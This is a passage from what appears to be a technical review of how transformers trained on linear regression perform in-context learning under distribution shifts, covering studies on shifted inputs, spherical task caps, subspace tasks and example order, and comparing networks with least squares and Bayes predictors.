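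In the orthant test, inputs with fixed signs have a nonzero mean, which gives their second-moment matrix a condition number of about 36. Some of the moderate increase in error may therefore come from this skew rather than from the mismatch between the examples and the query.

Hill and colleagues suggest that the network of Garg and colleagues did well because the distribution shifted within the prompt, between the examples and the query, rather than between training and testing. That fits the orthant test but not the subspace test, where the examples and the query lie in the same subspace and both differ from the training inputs. The range of directions in the training inputs explains the results better. Garg and colleagues trained their network on inputs in all directions, so each test input resembled training inputs and only the combination was new. In contrast, each input in $B$ was unlike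 any training input.

The training curriculum is also unlikely to explain this robustness, since a network trained without it in 20 dimensions was about as robust. It was a possible explanation because it began with inputs confined to a few coordinates, which might have prepared the network for low-dimensional prompts.

A third way of moving the inputs is to shift their mean. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on standard Gaussian inputs in 10 dimensions and then added 2 or 4 to every coordinate. The transformers' errors grew gradually with the smaller shift, and with the larger one the transformers no longer learned from the examples. The shifts make the inputs about 2.2 and 4.1 times as long and give the second-moment matrix condition numbers of 41 and 161. A failure could therefore be due to the inputs'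 length, skew or direction.

### Tasks absent from training

Some networks generalise further than the Bayes predictor for their training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used unit weight vectors in 10 dimensions as tasks. They trained each network only on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction $v$, a region called a spherical cap, and then tested it on tasks at every angle from $v$.

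With noiseless labels and caps narrower than about 120°, the networks did well only on tasks inside the cap. With wider caps, they did about equally well on all tasks, including those almost opposite to $v$. Label noise with a variance of 0.25 raised this threshold to about 135°.

The Bayes predictor for a 120° cap cannot predict accurately on tasks far outside the cap. On long prompts with very little noise, its estimate approaches the vector in the cap closest to the true task. For a task at 175°, that vector is 55° away, which gives an error of 85% of the label variance. The networks' low errors therefore rule out the Bayes predictor for their training prior. Goddard and colleagues leave open which other prior, if any, would describe the networks.

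The narrower caps test whether a network's predictions are linear in the labels. Reversing a task, from $w$ to $-w$, only changes the sign of every label, so a predictor that is linear in the labels and accurate on $w$ is also accurate on $-w$. A 90° cap contains either $w$ or $-w$ for every possible task, so such a predictor would be accurate everywhere if it were accurate on the cap. Networks trained on caps of 90° or slightly more still failed outside them, so they were not linear in the labels. On short prompts, the networks trained on narrow caps outperformed least squares within the cap, as expected if they had learned the restricted prior.

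The transition stayed near 120° in both 3 and 10 dimensions, although a 120° cap covers 75% of all directions in 3 dimensions and 94% in 10, so it does not depend on a fixed share of the task space. It also stayed there for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers. Besides a wide enough cap, the networks needed many distinct tasks, as they do at the task-diversity threshold for finite pools. When Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs, rather than the tasks, to a cap, they found a less regular transition near 105°. They suggest that too little variety in the training inputs explains the failures that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz reported.

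*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* studies tasks that lie between two training regions. Half of the training tasks come from one $r$-dimensional subspace and half from another, orthogonal to the first. A test task at an angle $\theta$ to the first subspace is a combination that never occurs in training. The paper proves that an optimally trained layer of linear attention handles every angle equally well on long prompts. If the test prompts are at least as long as the training prompts, the error stays within $\delta$ of the noise variance when the training prompts have more than

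$$\bigl(2(r+\sigma^2)+1\bigr)\left(\frac{r}{\delta} - 1\right)$$

examples. For $r = 5$ and no noise, keeping the error below 10% of the label variance takes about 100 examples.

The layer succeeds because of its limited architecture. It applies one fixed matrix to its estimate of $w$, so it cannot identify which subspace a task belongs to, and the best fixed matrix keeps every direction in both subspaces. The Bayes predictor does select a subspace, so on a task halfway between the two, with very little noise, its estimate lies in one of them and misses half of the squared length of $w$. A GPT-2 model could in principle have learned to select a subspace too, but in the paper's experiments its error also approached zero at every angle on long prompts.

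Networks do not always generalise to every linear combination of the tasks they trained on. Even a 15° cap contains enough vectors to span the whole space, yet the network trained on it failed outside the cap.

### The order of the examples

The order of the examples affects the result of gradient descent if it updates on one example at a time, but not if it uses the full batch. Take two examples with $x = 1$ and labels 1 and 3, and a step size of 0.5. Starting from zero, one pass gives a weight of 1.75 if the label 3 comes last and 1.25 if it comes first. One full-batch step gives 2 in either order. If a transformer's predictions depend on order, that counts against full-batch gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares, but not against every form of gradient descent.

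Pretrained language models' predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi use this sensitivity to compare in-context learning with gradient descent, since a model that ran full-batch gradient descent exactly would make the same predictions whatever the order.

In the regression experiments, the examples are independent given the task, so the best predictor must ignore their order. In ordinary text, however, order carries information, and a model that predicts text well has reason to use it. Order sensitivity in a language model is therefore evidence that the model doesn't exactly match an order-free algorithm, but not that it infers poorly.

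Ignoring the order of the examples is also not enough for good regression. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz compared transformers with networks that average over the examples and so ignore their order by construction. The transformers came closer to least squares on ordinary prompts and performed better under the smaller shift in the inputs.

### What a failure outside the range shows

The failures show that these networks do not equal a textbook estimator on all inputs. However, the training objective suggests that a network could fail in this way and still use the estimator on ordinary prompts. As Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out, minimising the loss fixes the predictions only on prompts that training can produce. On other prompts, the predictions depend on the architecture and the optimiser.

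Training on Gaussian data does little to constrain a network's predictions on very rare prompts, even though the data can in principle include any prompt. Suppose that a network matches least squares except when the weight vector is at least twice the typical length in 20 dimensions, where it always predicts zero. Its squared error on those tasks would be about 80, but they are so rare that the average loss would rise by only about 0.0000003. The actual network's squared error at 40 examples is about 0.012, so the increase would have almost no effect on training.

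Hill and colleagues take the opposing view, as do Naim and colleagues. An algorithm such as least squares is a rule for all inputs, so unlike a collection of memorised responses, it also works on new ones. Naim and colleagues therefore distinguish in-context learning that works within the training distribution from in-context learning that works on any distribution, and they regard only the second as a sign that a model has learned an analytic method. On this view, a network that fails at twice the training scale never implemented the algorithm, even if it matched the algorithm's outputs within the training range.

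A network need not succeed on all inputs to count as having learned least squares, since even a standard least-squares program fails when its numbers exceed what the computer can store. However, that limit is known in advance and does not depend on the data used to test the program, whereas the networks fail close to the edge of their training data. It is therefore reasonable to deny that they have learned least squares as a general method, but this leaves open what they compute inside the training range. A network could run gradient steps there and fail on inputs outside the range only because its first layer does not encode them correctly.

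Out-of-range tests can still help choose between candidate predictors if the candidates themselves fail on different prompts. The table compares noiseless tests with enough examples to determine the task, and the Bayes predictor uses each network's own training prior.

| Change at test | Least squares | Bayes predictor | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks three times as large, Gaussian prior (Garg and colleagues) | accurate | accurate | accurate |
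| Inputs a third as long (Garg and colleagues) | accurate | accurate | fails |
| Tasks five times as large, bounded prior (Naim and colleagues) | accurate | fails | fails |
| Inputs in an unseen subspace (Hill and colleagues) | accurate | accurate | fails |
| Tasks in an unseen subspace (Hill and colleagues) | accurate | fails | fails |
| Tasks opposite a wide cap (Goddard and colleagues) | accurate | fails | accurate |
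| Tasks between two subspaces (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*) | accurate | fails | accurate |

Neither the Bayes predictor nor least squares accounts for all the results, although the networks differ between studies. Two of the failures fit only the Bayes predictor, and two of the successes fit only least squares. Neither explains the failures on unusual inputs, but these would be expected if the network approximates some estimator only on the inputs it has learned to process.

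How a network fails is more informative than the fact that it fails. If the inputs grow gradually, gradient descent with a fixed step size of $1/s_{\max}^2$ starts to diverge once they are more than 1.41 times their original length. If the inputs shrink, ridge regression with a fixed penalty predicts values that are too small, by an amount given by its formula. If the tasks grow, a Bayes predictor with a bounded prior cannot estimate a task beyond the edge of that prior. If a network fails at the point and in the direction expected of one of these predictors, the failure is evidence for that predictor.
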